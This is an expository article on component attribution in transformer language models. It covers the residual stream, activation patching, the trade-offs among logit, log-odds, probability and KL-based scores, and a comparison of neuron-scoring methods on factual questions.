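# Measures of component contribution to a language model's output and their reliability

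## How components write to a language model's output

Component attribution measures how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to the network's output. In a language model, the parts are layers, attention heads and single neurons, and the output is a probability for every possible next piece of text. Component attribution is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations trained networks perform. Researchers use the scores to look for the parts behind a particular behaviour, such as recalling a fact, and sometimes to decide which parts to edit. Several scoring methods are in common use, and they often give different results for the same part of the same model on the same sentence. Much of the difference comes from how these models assemble a prediction.

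### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every token position. Each layer has two parts: an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward layer (also MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the old one. In the notation of Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, the vector at one position after layer l is

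h_l = h_(l-1) + A_l + F_l

where A_l is the output of the attention layer and F_l that of the feed-forward layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back.

Both terms split further. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head forms a weighted sum of vectors from the current and earlier positions, after passing them through its own matrices. Programmers usually stack the heads' results and multiply them by one large matrix, but as Elhage and colleagues show, this equals giving each head its own block of the matrix and adding up the products. So A_l is a sum over heads. The feed-forward output is a sum over neurons:

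F_l = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + … + m_N v_N

Each v_k is a column of a weight matrix and stays fixed after training. The coefficient m_k, the neuron's activation, changes with the input. Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and 11,008 feed-forward neurons. Its final vector at any position is therefore the token's starting vector plus the outputs of 1,024 heads and 352,256 neurons.

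Newer designs keep this structure. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives the same additive update for transformers that normalise each part's input and use gated feed-forward layers, and identifies this additivity as what makes attribution possible. Gating changes how the model computes the coefficient m_k, but each neuron still adds m_k times a fixed vector.

### From the sum to a prediction

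The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position alone. It first normalises that vector. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The older LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean and adds a learned constant. Next the model multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This yields one number per token, the token's logit. Finally the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

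p(w) = exp(logit of w) / sum of exp(logit of j) over all tokens j

Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so without the normalisation, one could multiply each head's and each neuron's output by the column for "Rome" and add the products to get the logit of "Rome". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the logits in this form, with one term for every component. One can then ask how much of the total each term supplied.

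The normalisation makes a component's contribution harder to measure because it divides by a number that depends on all the components. For example, the components a = (3, 0) and b = (0, 4) sum to (3, 4). The root mean square of this vector is about 3.54, so RMSNorm without its learned factors turns it into about (0.85, 1.13). Without b, the vector is (3, 0), its root mean square is about 2.12, and its first entry after normalisation is about 1.41. Removing b therefore raises the first entry by two thirds, even though b adds nothing to that entry.

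The usual remedy is to freeze the divisor at its value from the original run and divide every component's output by it. The shares then add up again. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) tested three models of three to four billion parameters, from the Qwen3, SmolLM3 and Llama 3.2 families. It found that the shares of all heads and feed-forward layers summed to within 0.05 nats of the model's own logit (a nat is one unit of logit or natural logarithm).

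Freezing the divisor can, however, substantially change a component's score. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) scored every attention head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 text sequences in two ways: with the frozen divisor, and by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and normalising again. On average, the two scores differed by 49% of the size of the second one, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model until it could run with a constant in place of every such divisor. In that copy the difference was zero, so the normalisation accounts for the whole gap. The frozen score is better for measuring a head's share of the actual total, and the other is better for measuring the effect of deleting the head's output just before the final normalisation. The average difference doesn't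 show whether the two methods would rank the heads differently.

The softmax creates two further difficulties. First, adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, so a component can add a lot to the logit of "Rome" without affecting the prediction if it adds as much to every other logit. Second, a component's effect on a probability depends on which components have already been added. Suppose the target token has a probability of 50%, and two components each add 2 to its logit and nothing to any other. Adding the first raises the probability to 88%, and adding the second raises it to 98%. The two contribute equally to the logit, but the first accounts for 38 percentage points of the increase and the second for 10, and reversing the order swaps these figures.

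### Direct contribution and total effect

A component's direct contribution is the change its output makes to the final logits through the final sum, excluding its influence on later components. But later components take their input from the same residual stream. If A_l changes, the feed-forward layer after it receives a different vector and computes a different F_l, and the same happens in every later layer. A component's total effect is the change in the model's output when we alter the component and recompute everything after it.

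*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses causal graphs to distinguish total, direct and indirect effects. The total effect of intervening on a node is the change in the output when the intervention spreads along all paths. The direct effect counts only the path straight from the node to the output, and the indirect effect counts all the others. Path patching can isolate a single path by intervening on a specific computational pathway instead of a whole component (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026).

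A component can have a large effect on the output without contributing to it directly. Gao and Gao gave models about a dozen example sentences, each followed by an invented label such as "foo" or "bar", and then a new sentence to label. They identified about twenty heads in the middle layers that copy the class of each example sentence (a complaint, say, or a compliment) into the vector at the label that follows it. Together these heads carry 64% to 92% of the effect that changing a sentence's class has on the answer. Their direct contribution at those labels is exactly zero, because the model predicts only from the last position and the labels come earlier. Heads in the upper layers later read the stored information and add the matching label at the last position. Direct scores therefore identify the upper heads but miss the middle-layer heads that supplied the information, which can be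 found by intervening on the middle layers.

Yu and Ananiadou make a similar distinction among neurons. Their "value neurons" add information about the answer to the final vector, while their "query neurons" mainly activate the value neurons and may contain no information about the answer themselves. Conversely, a component with a large direct contribution may have a small total effect, because later parts of the model make up for some of the loss when it is removed.

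### Ablation and patching

Researchers measure a component's total effect by intervening on the model while it runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the ways to do this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome".

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with an uninformative value. Zero ablation sets the output of, say, one feed-forward layer to a vector of zeros while the model runs on the prompt, lets the later layers recompute, and measures how far the logit of "Rome" falls. Zero has no special meaning inside the network, though, and if a component's output always includes some constant part, zero ablation removes that part too. Mean ablation keeps it by inserting the component's average output over a dataset. With either method, a drop in the logit is hard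 to interpret, because the layer may have carried the identity of the landmark, the fact that the text is English, or the fact that the sentence is about a location. Ferrando and colleagues add that zeros and random noise can push the model into internal states that it never reaches on real text.

Activation patching controls for this by using a second prompt. Here "The Colosseum is in" is the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" the corrupted one, for which the right answer is "Paris". The experiment takes three runs:

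1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the outputs of its components.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save those outputs too.
3. Run it on one of the two prompts again, but overwrite one component's output with the saved output from the other prompt, and see how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" move.

The third run can patch in either direction. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, which names the Louvre, and replaces one component's output with its output from the clean run, where the prompt names the Colosseum. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that component's clean output was sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. In noising, the researcher patches a component's corrupted output into the clean run. If the model no longer answers "Rome", the clean output was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

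Both results concern only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so a component that handles the language or the request produces much the same output in both runs, and swapping it changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find the components that handle language. They suggest comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" to find those that select which property of the landmark to recall.

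A component can also be called "sufficient" when the answer depends on other components too. In another of their examples, an imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, even though the head is also necessary, because the neuron's saved activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel".

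### Why the two directions find different parts

Heimersheim and Nanda show the asymmetry with two components, A and B, that feed into a third, C, the only one connected directly to the output. Let 1 stand for a component's clean state and 0 for its corrupted state. In an AND gate, C is 1 only if both A and B are 1. In an OR gate, C is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches A and leaves B alone.

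| Gate | Patch on A | State of A and B | State of C | Does the test reveal A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | clean into corrupted | 1, 0 | stays 0 | no |
| AND | corrupted into clean | 0, 1 | falls from 1 to 0 | yes |
| OR | clean into corrupted | 1, 0 | rises from 0 to 1 | yes |
| OR | corrupted into clean | 0, 1 | stays 1 | no |

The same holds for B. A researcher who only patches corrupted activations into clean runs will miss both inputs of an OR gate, and one who only patches clean activations into corrupted runs will miss both inputs of an AND gate.

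Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such gates in GPT-2 small. They searched for important connections by both noising and denoising. They classed connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as additive. To check these classes, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. Removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one for AND gates, and a clearly larger effect for additive connections. For OR gates, removing one connection had little effect.

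They also examined a task in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Almost all the OR connections in this task came from components with the same function, which suggests that these components are backups for one another. AND connections typically joined components with different functions. The sorting assumes that the two searches return about equally many connections; otherwise it misclassifies some additive ones. Since most circuit searches use noising, they are most likely to miss backups.

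### What researchers want from a score

Researchers often need only to rank components. With 352,256 neurons to choose from, they need a short list for closer study, and a score that distorts the sizes of contributions is adequate for this as long as it keeps their order.

To divide credit additively, Yu and Ananiadou also want the score of two vectors together to be close to the sum of their separate scores. Neuron scores can then be added up into layer scores and the totals compared. Scores from removing one component at a time don't always meet this requirement. In the AND gate above, removing either input eliminates the whole effect, so the two scores add up to 200%. In the OR gate, removing either input changes nothing, so the scores add up to zero even though the two inputs together produce the whole effect. The frozen direct contributions do add up, but they leave out all influence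 on later components.

Researchers who want to know where to intervene care about the total effect and whether changing a few components is enough to produce it. A high score does not guarantee that a few components are enough. Gao and Gao found that ablating six of the middle-layer heads that copy a sentence's class to its label did no more damage than ablating six random heads in the same layers. No single head of this kind accounted for more than 5% of the effect.

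## One added vector scored by six measures

A component's direct contribution to the output is a list of numbers, one for each token, which the model adds to the logits. Six common measures each turn this list into a single score. They can be compared on a small example from Yu and Ananiadou, in which the vocabulary has four tokens with logits [1, 2, 3, 4]. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. A component then adds [3, 1, 1, 1], which changes the logits to [4, 3, 4, 5] and the probabilities to 0.20, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.53.

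Take the first token as the target. Its raw logit rises from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. Its logit difference from the fourth token goes from -3 to -1, a gain of 2. Its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1-p), go from -3.41 to -1.41, also a gain of 2. Its log-probability rises by 1.81, from -3.44 to -1.63, and its probability rises by 0.16. The sixth measure, KL divergence, compares all four probabilities at once:

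KL = sum of p_i log(p_i / q_i) over all tokens i

Here p_i is the old probability of token i and q_i is the new one. The KL divergence is 0.12 nats. It is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions would give 0.21 nats.

### General formulas

Let v_i be the amount the component adds to the logit of token i, w the target token and r the chosen wrong token. Adding the component multiplies the denominator of the softmax by S, the sum of p_i exp(v_i) over all tokens.

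| Measure | Change caused by the component |
|---|---|
| Raw logit | v_w |
| Logit difference | v_w - v_r |
| Log-odds | v_w - log((S - p_w exp(v_w)) / (1 - p_w)) |
| Log-probability | v_w - log S |
| Probability | p_w (exp(v_w) / S - 1) |
| KL divergence | log S - sum of p_i v_i |

The first two scores depend only on what the component adds. The other four also depend on the old probabilities, so the same component gets a different score when the rest of the model produces a different distribution. In the log-odds formula, though, the old probabilities cancel if the component adds the same amount c to every token except the target, and the change is v_w - c.

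The next table applies the formulas to six vectors. All except [0, 0, 1, -1] come from Yu and Ananiadou's example, and the target is always the first token.

| Added vector | Raw logit | Logit difference | Log-odds | Log-probability | Probability | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 1, 1] | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.81 | 0.165 | 0.12 |
| [6, 4, 4, 4] | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1.81 | 0.165 | 0.12 |
| [1, 1, 1, 3] | 1 | -2 | -1.66 | -1.63 | -0.026 | 0.34 |
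| [0, 0, 1, -1] | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| [6, 2, 2, 2] | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3.00 | 0.612 | 0.87 |
| [-6, -2, -2, -2] | -6 | -4 | -4 | -3.97 | -0.031 | 0.10 |

The vector [6, 4, 4, 4] is [3, 1, 1, 1] with 3 added to every entry. Both give the same output probabilities, but the raw-logit score doubles. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about comparing two copies of a model. If every logit differs by the same constant c, the mean squared difference in logits is c squared, while the KL divergence is zero. With [1, 1, 1, 3], the raw-logit score has the wrong sign, because the token's logit rises by 1 although the token becomes less likely.

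Subtracting the average over the vocabulary from every logit, as McGrath and colleagues did, partly solves this problem. Both [3, 1, 1, 1] and [6, 4, 4, 4] then score 1.5, and [1, 1, 1, 3] scores -0.5. But the average gives an implausible token as much weight as a plausible one. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a component that adds 3 to the two leading candidates and nothing to the others gets a centred score of almost 3 for each, although it does not favour either over the other.

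The logit difference avoids this problem by comparing the target with a specific rival, but it ignores every other token. Adding [0, 0, 1, -1] swaps the logits of the third and fourth tokens. The target's probability doesn't change, but the logit difference rises by 1 because the fourth token's logit falls by 1. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately. They are particularly concerned about patching into a corrupted run, where the wrong answer usually starts with a high probability. Any patch that damages the model can then lower the wrong answer's logit and appear to favour the right answer.

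The swap has the second-highest KL divergence in the table. KL measures any shift in probability, including shifts between tokens unrelated to the question. It also has no sign, so it cannot show whether a component helps or harms the target.

A neuron's activation multiplies a fixed vector, so the last two rows show the effect of changing the activation. Doubling [3, 1, 1, 1] doubles the three logit-based scores, but it multiplies the log-probability gain by 1.7, the probability gain by 3.7 and the KL divergence by 7. Reversing the sign of the doubled vector turns a probability gain of 61 points into a loss of 3 points, because the token's probability started at only about 3%.

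### Saturation

How strongly each measure reacts depends on the target's probability p. If only the target's own logit changes, by a very small amount, the slopes are:

- p(1-p) for the probability
- 1-p for the log-probability
- 1 for the log-odds, the logit difference and the raw logit

The slope of the probability is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and it approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The slope of the log-probability approaches zero only as p approaches 1. The table shows the effect of a larger step, which raises the target's logit by 2 from three starting points and leaves every other logit unchanged.

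| Starting probability | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability | Gain in log-odds | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.9 points | 1.94 | 2 | 0.042 |
| 0.27 | 46 points | 1.00 | 2 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 points | 0.009 | 2 | 0.011 |

The same addition can thus receive probability scores that differ fiftyfold and log-probability scores that differ two hundredfold. Its probability score is highest in the middle row, and its log-probability score is highest in the first. The choice of measure can therefore change a ranking of layers, because early components typically act while the answer is still improbable. Yu and Ananiadou found that probability increase favours neurons in the deepest layers. A slope close to zero is also a problem for methods that estimate a component's effect from gradients.

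Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derived a more general version of the probability slope. They add a vector to a model's internal state and ask how much this raises the total probability of a set of tokens that express some concept, such as refusal. To a first approximation, the rise is the product of three factors:

1. the standard deviation of the resulting logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability
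2. the square root of P(1-P), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens
3. the correlation between the logit changes and membership of the set.

If the set contains a single token and the intervention raises only that token's logit by d, the first factor is d times the square root of p(1-p) and the third is 1. The product is d times p(1-p), where p(1-p) is the slope given above.

The second factor, which Shafran and Geva call responsiveness, is a property of the prediction at that moment and doesn't depend on the component. In tests on 50 concepts and four models of seven to nine billion parameters (from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families), low responsiveness reduced the effect of an intervention by 95%. As long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that interventions added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were most likely beforehand. Random directions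 produced the same pattern, so the limit appears to come mainly from the context. A low probability score can therefore mean that the answer was nearly impossible in that sentence, whatever the component did.

Researchers run into this limit on ordinary datasets. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) measured moral judgements by comparing the total probability of four words of approval with that of four words of disapproval. In 59% of the examples, the probability of approval was below 0.1, where changes in probability were negligible, so the study used the difference between the logarithms of the two totals instead. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tried an average probability difference between words for living and non-living things, which is easier to interpret, but chose an average logit difference because the probability values were numerically compressed.

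### Small contributions under KL divergence

KL divergence behaves differently from the other five measures when a contribution is small. It is zero if the component adds nothing, and it cannot be negative, so zero is its minimum. At a minimum the slope is zero. The first term that remains is quadratic, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) derives in detail. In the notation used above:

KL ≈ 1/2 × variance of v_i, with each token weighted by its old probability p_i

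*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses the same relation to compare whole language models, replacing v_i with the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

Halving a small contribution therefore reduces its KL score to a quarter. The vector [3, 1, 1, 1] is not quite small enough to follow this rule exactly. Its KL divergence is 0.122 at full strength, 0.0216 at half, 0.0046 at a quarter and 0.0010 at an eighth. The successive ratios of 0.18, 0.21 and 0.23 approach a quarter. The log-probability gain at half strength is 0.95, slightly more than half of the full-strength gain of 1.81.

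Shafran and Geva tested the quadratic prediction in their four models. They pushed the internal state in 64 random directions at 14 strengths between 0.3 and 128, and let the remaining layers recompute. The resulting KL divergence closely matched the prediction, so the quadratic rule also describes total effects, as long as the later layers respond roughly in proportion to the push.

The quadratic rule makes KL a poor measure for dividing credit among many small components. If ten identical neurons together cause a small change, each neuron alone gets about a hundredth of the joint score, and the ten scores add up to only a tenth of it. Two components that push in opposite directions each get a positive score, even though their joint effect may be zero. Very small KL values are also more prone to rounding errors.

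### The proposal to use log-odds

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued for log-odds as the standard scale. They gave Meta's 2023 Llama-2-chat models a factual sentence to complete and forbade them to use one word. Forbidding the correct answer lowered its odds more than a thousandfold on average, compared with forbidding some other word. To find the components responsible for this drop, they needed a measure that works both when the answer is nearly certain and when it is nearly impossible.

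The main example is a token whose probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. The probability rises by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by only 0.01 nats. But if all other logits stay the same, the token's logit must rise by 9.22 to produce this change, and the log-odds rise by the same amount. In the opposite case, a fall from 1% to 0.0001%, the probability again changes by less than one percentage point, but the log-probability falls by 9.21 nats. The log-probability therefore barely reflects the change near certainty but does reflect the one near zero.

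Wang and colleagues prove that raising the logit of a token w by c, with the other logits fixed, raises the log-odds of w by c. Let s be the sum of exp(logit) over all the other tokens. The odds of w are exp(logit of w)/s, so the log-odds are the logit of w minus log s. Adding c to the logit of w does not change s, so it adds c to the log-odds.

The change in log-odds also has a Bayesian interpretation. New evidence multiplies the odds someone gives to an event by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the event occurs divided by its probability if it does not. For independent pieces of evidence, the logarithms of these factors add. If each component supplied independent evidence about the next token, its change in log-odds would be the strength of its evidence.

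They tested how far this holds by splitting the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components: the starting vector, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward layers. They replaced a component's output at the last position with its output from the run in which the right answer was forbidden. Later components did not recompute, so the scores measure direct contributions. Replacing the 35 top-ranked components suppressed the right answer as strongly as replacing all 1,057. When they replaced only the first few, the joint effect was close to the sum of the separate scores, but it exceeded the sum as they replaced more. The separate scores matched the joint effect better in the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters.

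We should expect some gap like this, because log-odds add exactly only if the other tokens' logits stay fixed or all shift by the same amount. Suppose the target has a logit of 0 and two rivals have logits of 5. One component lowers the first rival's logit by 5, and another lowers the second's by 5. Each component alone raises the target's log-odds by only 0.69, because the remaining rival still dominates. Together they raise them by 5. The final normalisation, which Wang and colleagues recomputed after each swap, may also contribute to the gap.

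When one alternative token has nearly all the remaining probability, a token's log-odds nearly equal its logit difference from that alternative. Log-odds are also used outside the study of components: *TRAK* (2023), which estimates how each training example affects a model's predictions, uses log(p/(1-p)) as the output to explain because sums of separate contributions approximate it well. The paper describes the logit gap between the correct class and the next-highest one as an approximation of this quantity.

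### Credit that depends on the order

Log-probability gains, like probability gains, depend on what has been added before. Suppose there are only two tokens, the target starts 4 logits behind the other, and two components each add 4 to the target's logit. The first raises the target's probability from 1.8% to 50%, and the second raises it from 50% to 98.2%. Their log-probability gains are 3.33 and 0.67. If the components swap places, their scores swap too, although the components are identical. The probability gains are equal here, at 48 points each, only because the starting and final probabilities are symmetric around 50%.

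Testing each component by itself does not solve the problem. Adding each one alone to the starting state gives each a score of 3.33, and the total of 6.65 exceeds the actual gain of 4.00. Removing each one alone from the complete model gives each a score of 0.67, for a total of 1.35. This is a milder form of the shortfall in the OR gate, where the two scores added up to zero.

A model's layers add their outputs one after another, and Yu and Ananiadou's log-probability increase follows this order. They multiply the running vector by the unembedding matrix before and after the component's output is added, as though the model ended there, and subtract the earlier log-probability from the later one. The scores of successive layers then sum to the whole change. However, heads and neurons in the same layer add their outputs at the same time, so the model gives no order for them. An earlier layer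 may also receive a larger share only because it came first.

Game theory offers a way to treat all orders alike. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint reward among players, is a player's average gain over every order in which the players could arrive. In the form given by *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), for K players:

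Shapley value of X = 1/K! × sum over all orders of (value with X and those before it - value with those before it only)

The example has two orders, so each component's score is (3.33 + 0.67)/2 = 2.0. The scores always add up to the whole change because the gains within each order add up to it.

The calculation needs the model's output for every subset of components. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) obtains these outputs by giving each attention head a switch that is either 0 or 1. But K components have 2^K subsets. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) notes that the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 already have 4,096. The 1,057 components that Wang and colleagues scored have more than 10^300.

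Researchers have to approximate. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, scored the 144 heads of BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, by how much each head improved the models' accuracy in recognising grammatical sentences. They drew random orders instead of trying them all, and stopped following an order once fewer than half of the heads remained. They also stopped sampling a head once they could tell with 90% probability whether its value was positive or negative. This is enough to separate helpful heads from harmful ones, but it leaves the size of each head's value less certain. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) warns that sampled values can have loose error bounds. The free-energy analysis instead keeps only the effects of single heads and pairs, so it ignores any effect that requires three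 heads together.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, fitted additive scores directly. They switched off random sets of components, typically 5% or 10% at a time, recorded the output, and used linear regression to find the scores whose sums best predicted it. They measured the output as the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so saturation did not distort the data. The method took 50,000 to 200,000 ablated runs on image classifiers with 2,306 to 82,944 components. The scores predicted the effect of new ablations better than scores from removing one component at a time. They describe a model that is still largely intact, whereas a Shapley value also averages over states with almost everything switched off.

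### Direct logit attribution

For direct contributions there is a much cheaper way to remove the dependence on order: score them on a scale where they add. This is the idea of direct logit attribution. It takes the component's saved output from one ordinary run and computes how much that output adds to a token's final logit:

contribution of c to the logit of w = u_w · (g × c) / s

Here c is the component's output at the last position, u_w is the target's column of the unembedding matrix, and g contains the learned factors of the final normalisation. The divisor s is frozen at its value from the original run. With LayerNorm, the method first subtracts the average of c's entries from each entry. Replacing u_w with u_w - u_r gives the contribution to the logit difference. In the four-token example, the formula would return the entries of [3, 1, 1, 1] for the four tokens in turn.

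*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses this version to compare the attention and feed-forward layers of small models. Since the scores add, every order gives the same result, so a component's Shapley value on this scale is its direct logit attribution. One run of the model gives the scores of all components.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) leaves out the normalisation. It also splits each head's contribution by the position the head took information from, so that one can add up how much a stretch of the prompt contributed to the next token's logit. Leaving out the divisor does not change the order of components on a single prompt, because they all share it, but it makes comparisons between prompts less reliable, because the divisor varies. Leaving out the learned factors g can change the order even on one prompt, unless the unembedding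 matrix already includes them.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) starts from a linear approximation of how the logits would change if slightly more of a component's output were added to the final vector, including the effect of the addition on the divisor. The score it actually uses is a different quantity, which ignores the change in the divisor and multiplies the head's output directly by the unembedding. Scaling the whole final vector leaves the output of RMSNorm unchanged (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the divisor), so the contributions of all components under the linear approximation sum to zero. The linear approximation is suitable for predicting the effect of a small change, but it does not divide the logit among the components.

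None of these versions can show whether a large contribution mattered to the prediction. A head that adds 3 to the target token's logit gets the same score whether the token's probability was 27% or 99%.

### The case for each scale

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for finding out how a model works, because a component can easily change it by a fixed amount. A head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name changes the logit difference between that name and another by 1, whatever the other components have written. The head can't easily raise a probability by 20 points or multiply a logit difference by 1.5, because it would have to adjust its output to what the other components have written. They acknowledge exceptions, such as components whose output depends on how far ahead the answer already is. They also recommend computing several measures, since this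 adds little computation compared with running the model, and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence than any one score.

Log-probability is directly linked to training because the usual loss for a language model is minus the log-probability of the token that actually came next. When the target is that token, the increase in log-probability that a component causes equals the reduction in loss. On this view, saturation is not a defect. Moving a token from 99% to 99.9999% reduces the loss by only 0.01 nats, so training does little to encourage it. Log-probability has a drawback for locating mechanisms, because a component can raise it by promoting the target or by suppressing competing tokens, and the score does not distinguish the two.

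Probability determines which tokens a user sees. If the model draws its next token at random, the first token in the example appears 3% of the time without the component and 20% with it. If the model always picks the most likely token, adding the component doesn't change the output, because the fourth token still leads with 53%. Only the doubled vector, [6, 2, 2, 2], puts the first token ahead. Heimersheim and Nanda consider all-or-nothing measures, such as whether the top token changes, useful for confirming that a proposed circuit gives the right answers but misleading in the search for its parts, since all the credit can go to whichever component happens to cross the threshold.

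Even for users, small differences in probability can matter near 0 or 1. A model that gives the right answer with 99% probability makes about 10,000 mistakes in a million attempts, while one at 99.9999% makes about one. Log-odds reflect that difference. KL divergence is more useful when no single token represents the behaviour, such as when a researcher wants a reduced model to reproduce the full model's whole output distribution.

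## Eight scores for neurons compared on factual questions

Researchers can also compare measures by experiment. They score every neuron, remove the highest-scoring ones, and see how much worse the model's answers get. Yu and Ananiadou did this for eight scores. They drew their questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and used six kinds of answer: languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers and months. They kept only sentences for which the correct token was among the model's ten most likely tokens and ranked above all other words of the same kind. That left 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large, a 2019 model with 36 layers and 184,320 feed-forward neurons, and 3,141 for Llama-7B.

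Yu and Ananiadou then used each score to select ten feed-forward neurons for every sentence. They set these neurons' parameters to zero, ran the model again, and recorded the probability, log-probability and reciprocal rank of the correct token. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the token comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. If a score is good, removing the neurons selected with it should make all three measures fall a long way. Because the later layers recompute after the removal, the test checks each score against the neurons' total effect, which includes their influence on later components. None of the eight scores takes that influence into account.

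In the formulas below, m is the neuron's activation, v is its fixed output vector, and x is the running vector to which the neuron's layer adds its output. p(x) is the correct token's probability after applying the unembedding matrix and softmax to x. The rank is the correct token's position when all tokens are ordered by the scores from applying the unembedding matrix to v.

| Score used to pick ten neurons | Formula | GPT2-large, probability | Llama-7B, probability | Llama-7B, log-probability | Llama-7B, reciprocal rank |
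|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing removed) | | 7.1% | 21.5% | -2.24 | 0.551 |
| Log-probability increase | log p(x + mv) - log p(x) | 3.4% | 9.2% | -3.91 | 0.312 |
| Probability increase | p(x + mv) - p(x) | 3.7% | 10.0% | -3.57 | 0.345 |
| The neuron's own log-probability | log p(mv) | 3.6% | 10.8% | -3.35 | 0.339 |
| Activation over rank | size of m / rank | 4.0% | 13.0% | -3.06 | 0.389 |
| Rank | 1 / rank | 5.8% | 18.1% | -2.49 | 0.493 |
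| Vector norm | length of v | 7.1% | 21.3% | -2.25 | 0.549 |
| Activation times norm | size of m × length of v | 8.1% | 22.6% | -2.39 | 0.523 |
| Activation size | size of m | 8.6% | 22.9% | -2.35 | 0.529 |

Removing ten of Llama-7B's 352,256 feed-forward neurons, chosen by log-probability increase, cut the answer's average probability by more than half. This score produced the largest fall on all three measures in both models, but its lead over the next two, probability increase and the neuron's own log-probability, is small, and the results have no margins of error. Those two are too close to rank, since their order changes with the model and the measure.

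### Why size is a poor guide

The norm fails because v doesn't change after training. Its length is the same for every sentence, so the norm selects the same ten neurons whether the answer is "French" or "March". Activation size depends on the sentence but not on the answer, so a strongly active neuron may be promoting a competing token. Removing the most active neurons raised the answer's average probability slightly, from 21.5% to 22.9%, so on balance these neurons were promoting competing tokens. The average log-probability fell a little, which can happen if the answer becomes much less likely in a few sentences.

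Rank has the opposite weakness, because it identifies neurons whose vectors point towards the answer even if they are almost inactive. Combining rank with activation improves the result from 18.1% to 13.0%, but the combined score still ignores the sign of the activation. In Llama-7B a neuron's activation can be negative, which makes a vector that favours the answer work against it, as when the sign of [6, 2, 2, 2] was reversed in the four-token example.

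The neuron's own log-probability, log p(mv), reflects both sign and strength but ignores the rest of the model. Computing it amounts to adding the neuron's output to a vector of zeros, for which every token is equally likely. A neuron therefore scores no higher for suppressing the leading competitor than for suppressing a token with no chance of being chosen. Log-probability increase starts from the actual running vector, so a neuron scores higher for suppressing a likely competitor.

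### Why probability increase selects only late layers

In Llama-7B, probability increase selected neurons only from layers 23 to 31, counting the first layer as 0. Log-probability increase and the neuron's own log-probability also selected neurons from as early as layer 17. The pattern was similar in GPT2-large.

If a neuron raises the answer's log-probability by g, it raises the probability by p(x) × (exp(g) - 1), where p(x) is the answer's probability before the neuron's output is added. All feed-forward neurons in one layer share the same x, so the two scores rank them in the same order. The scores can order neurons differently only when the neurons come from different layers, where p(x) can differ. A gain of 0.5 nats raises the probability by 6.5 percentage points if it started at 10%, and by 0.065 points if it started at 0.1%.

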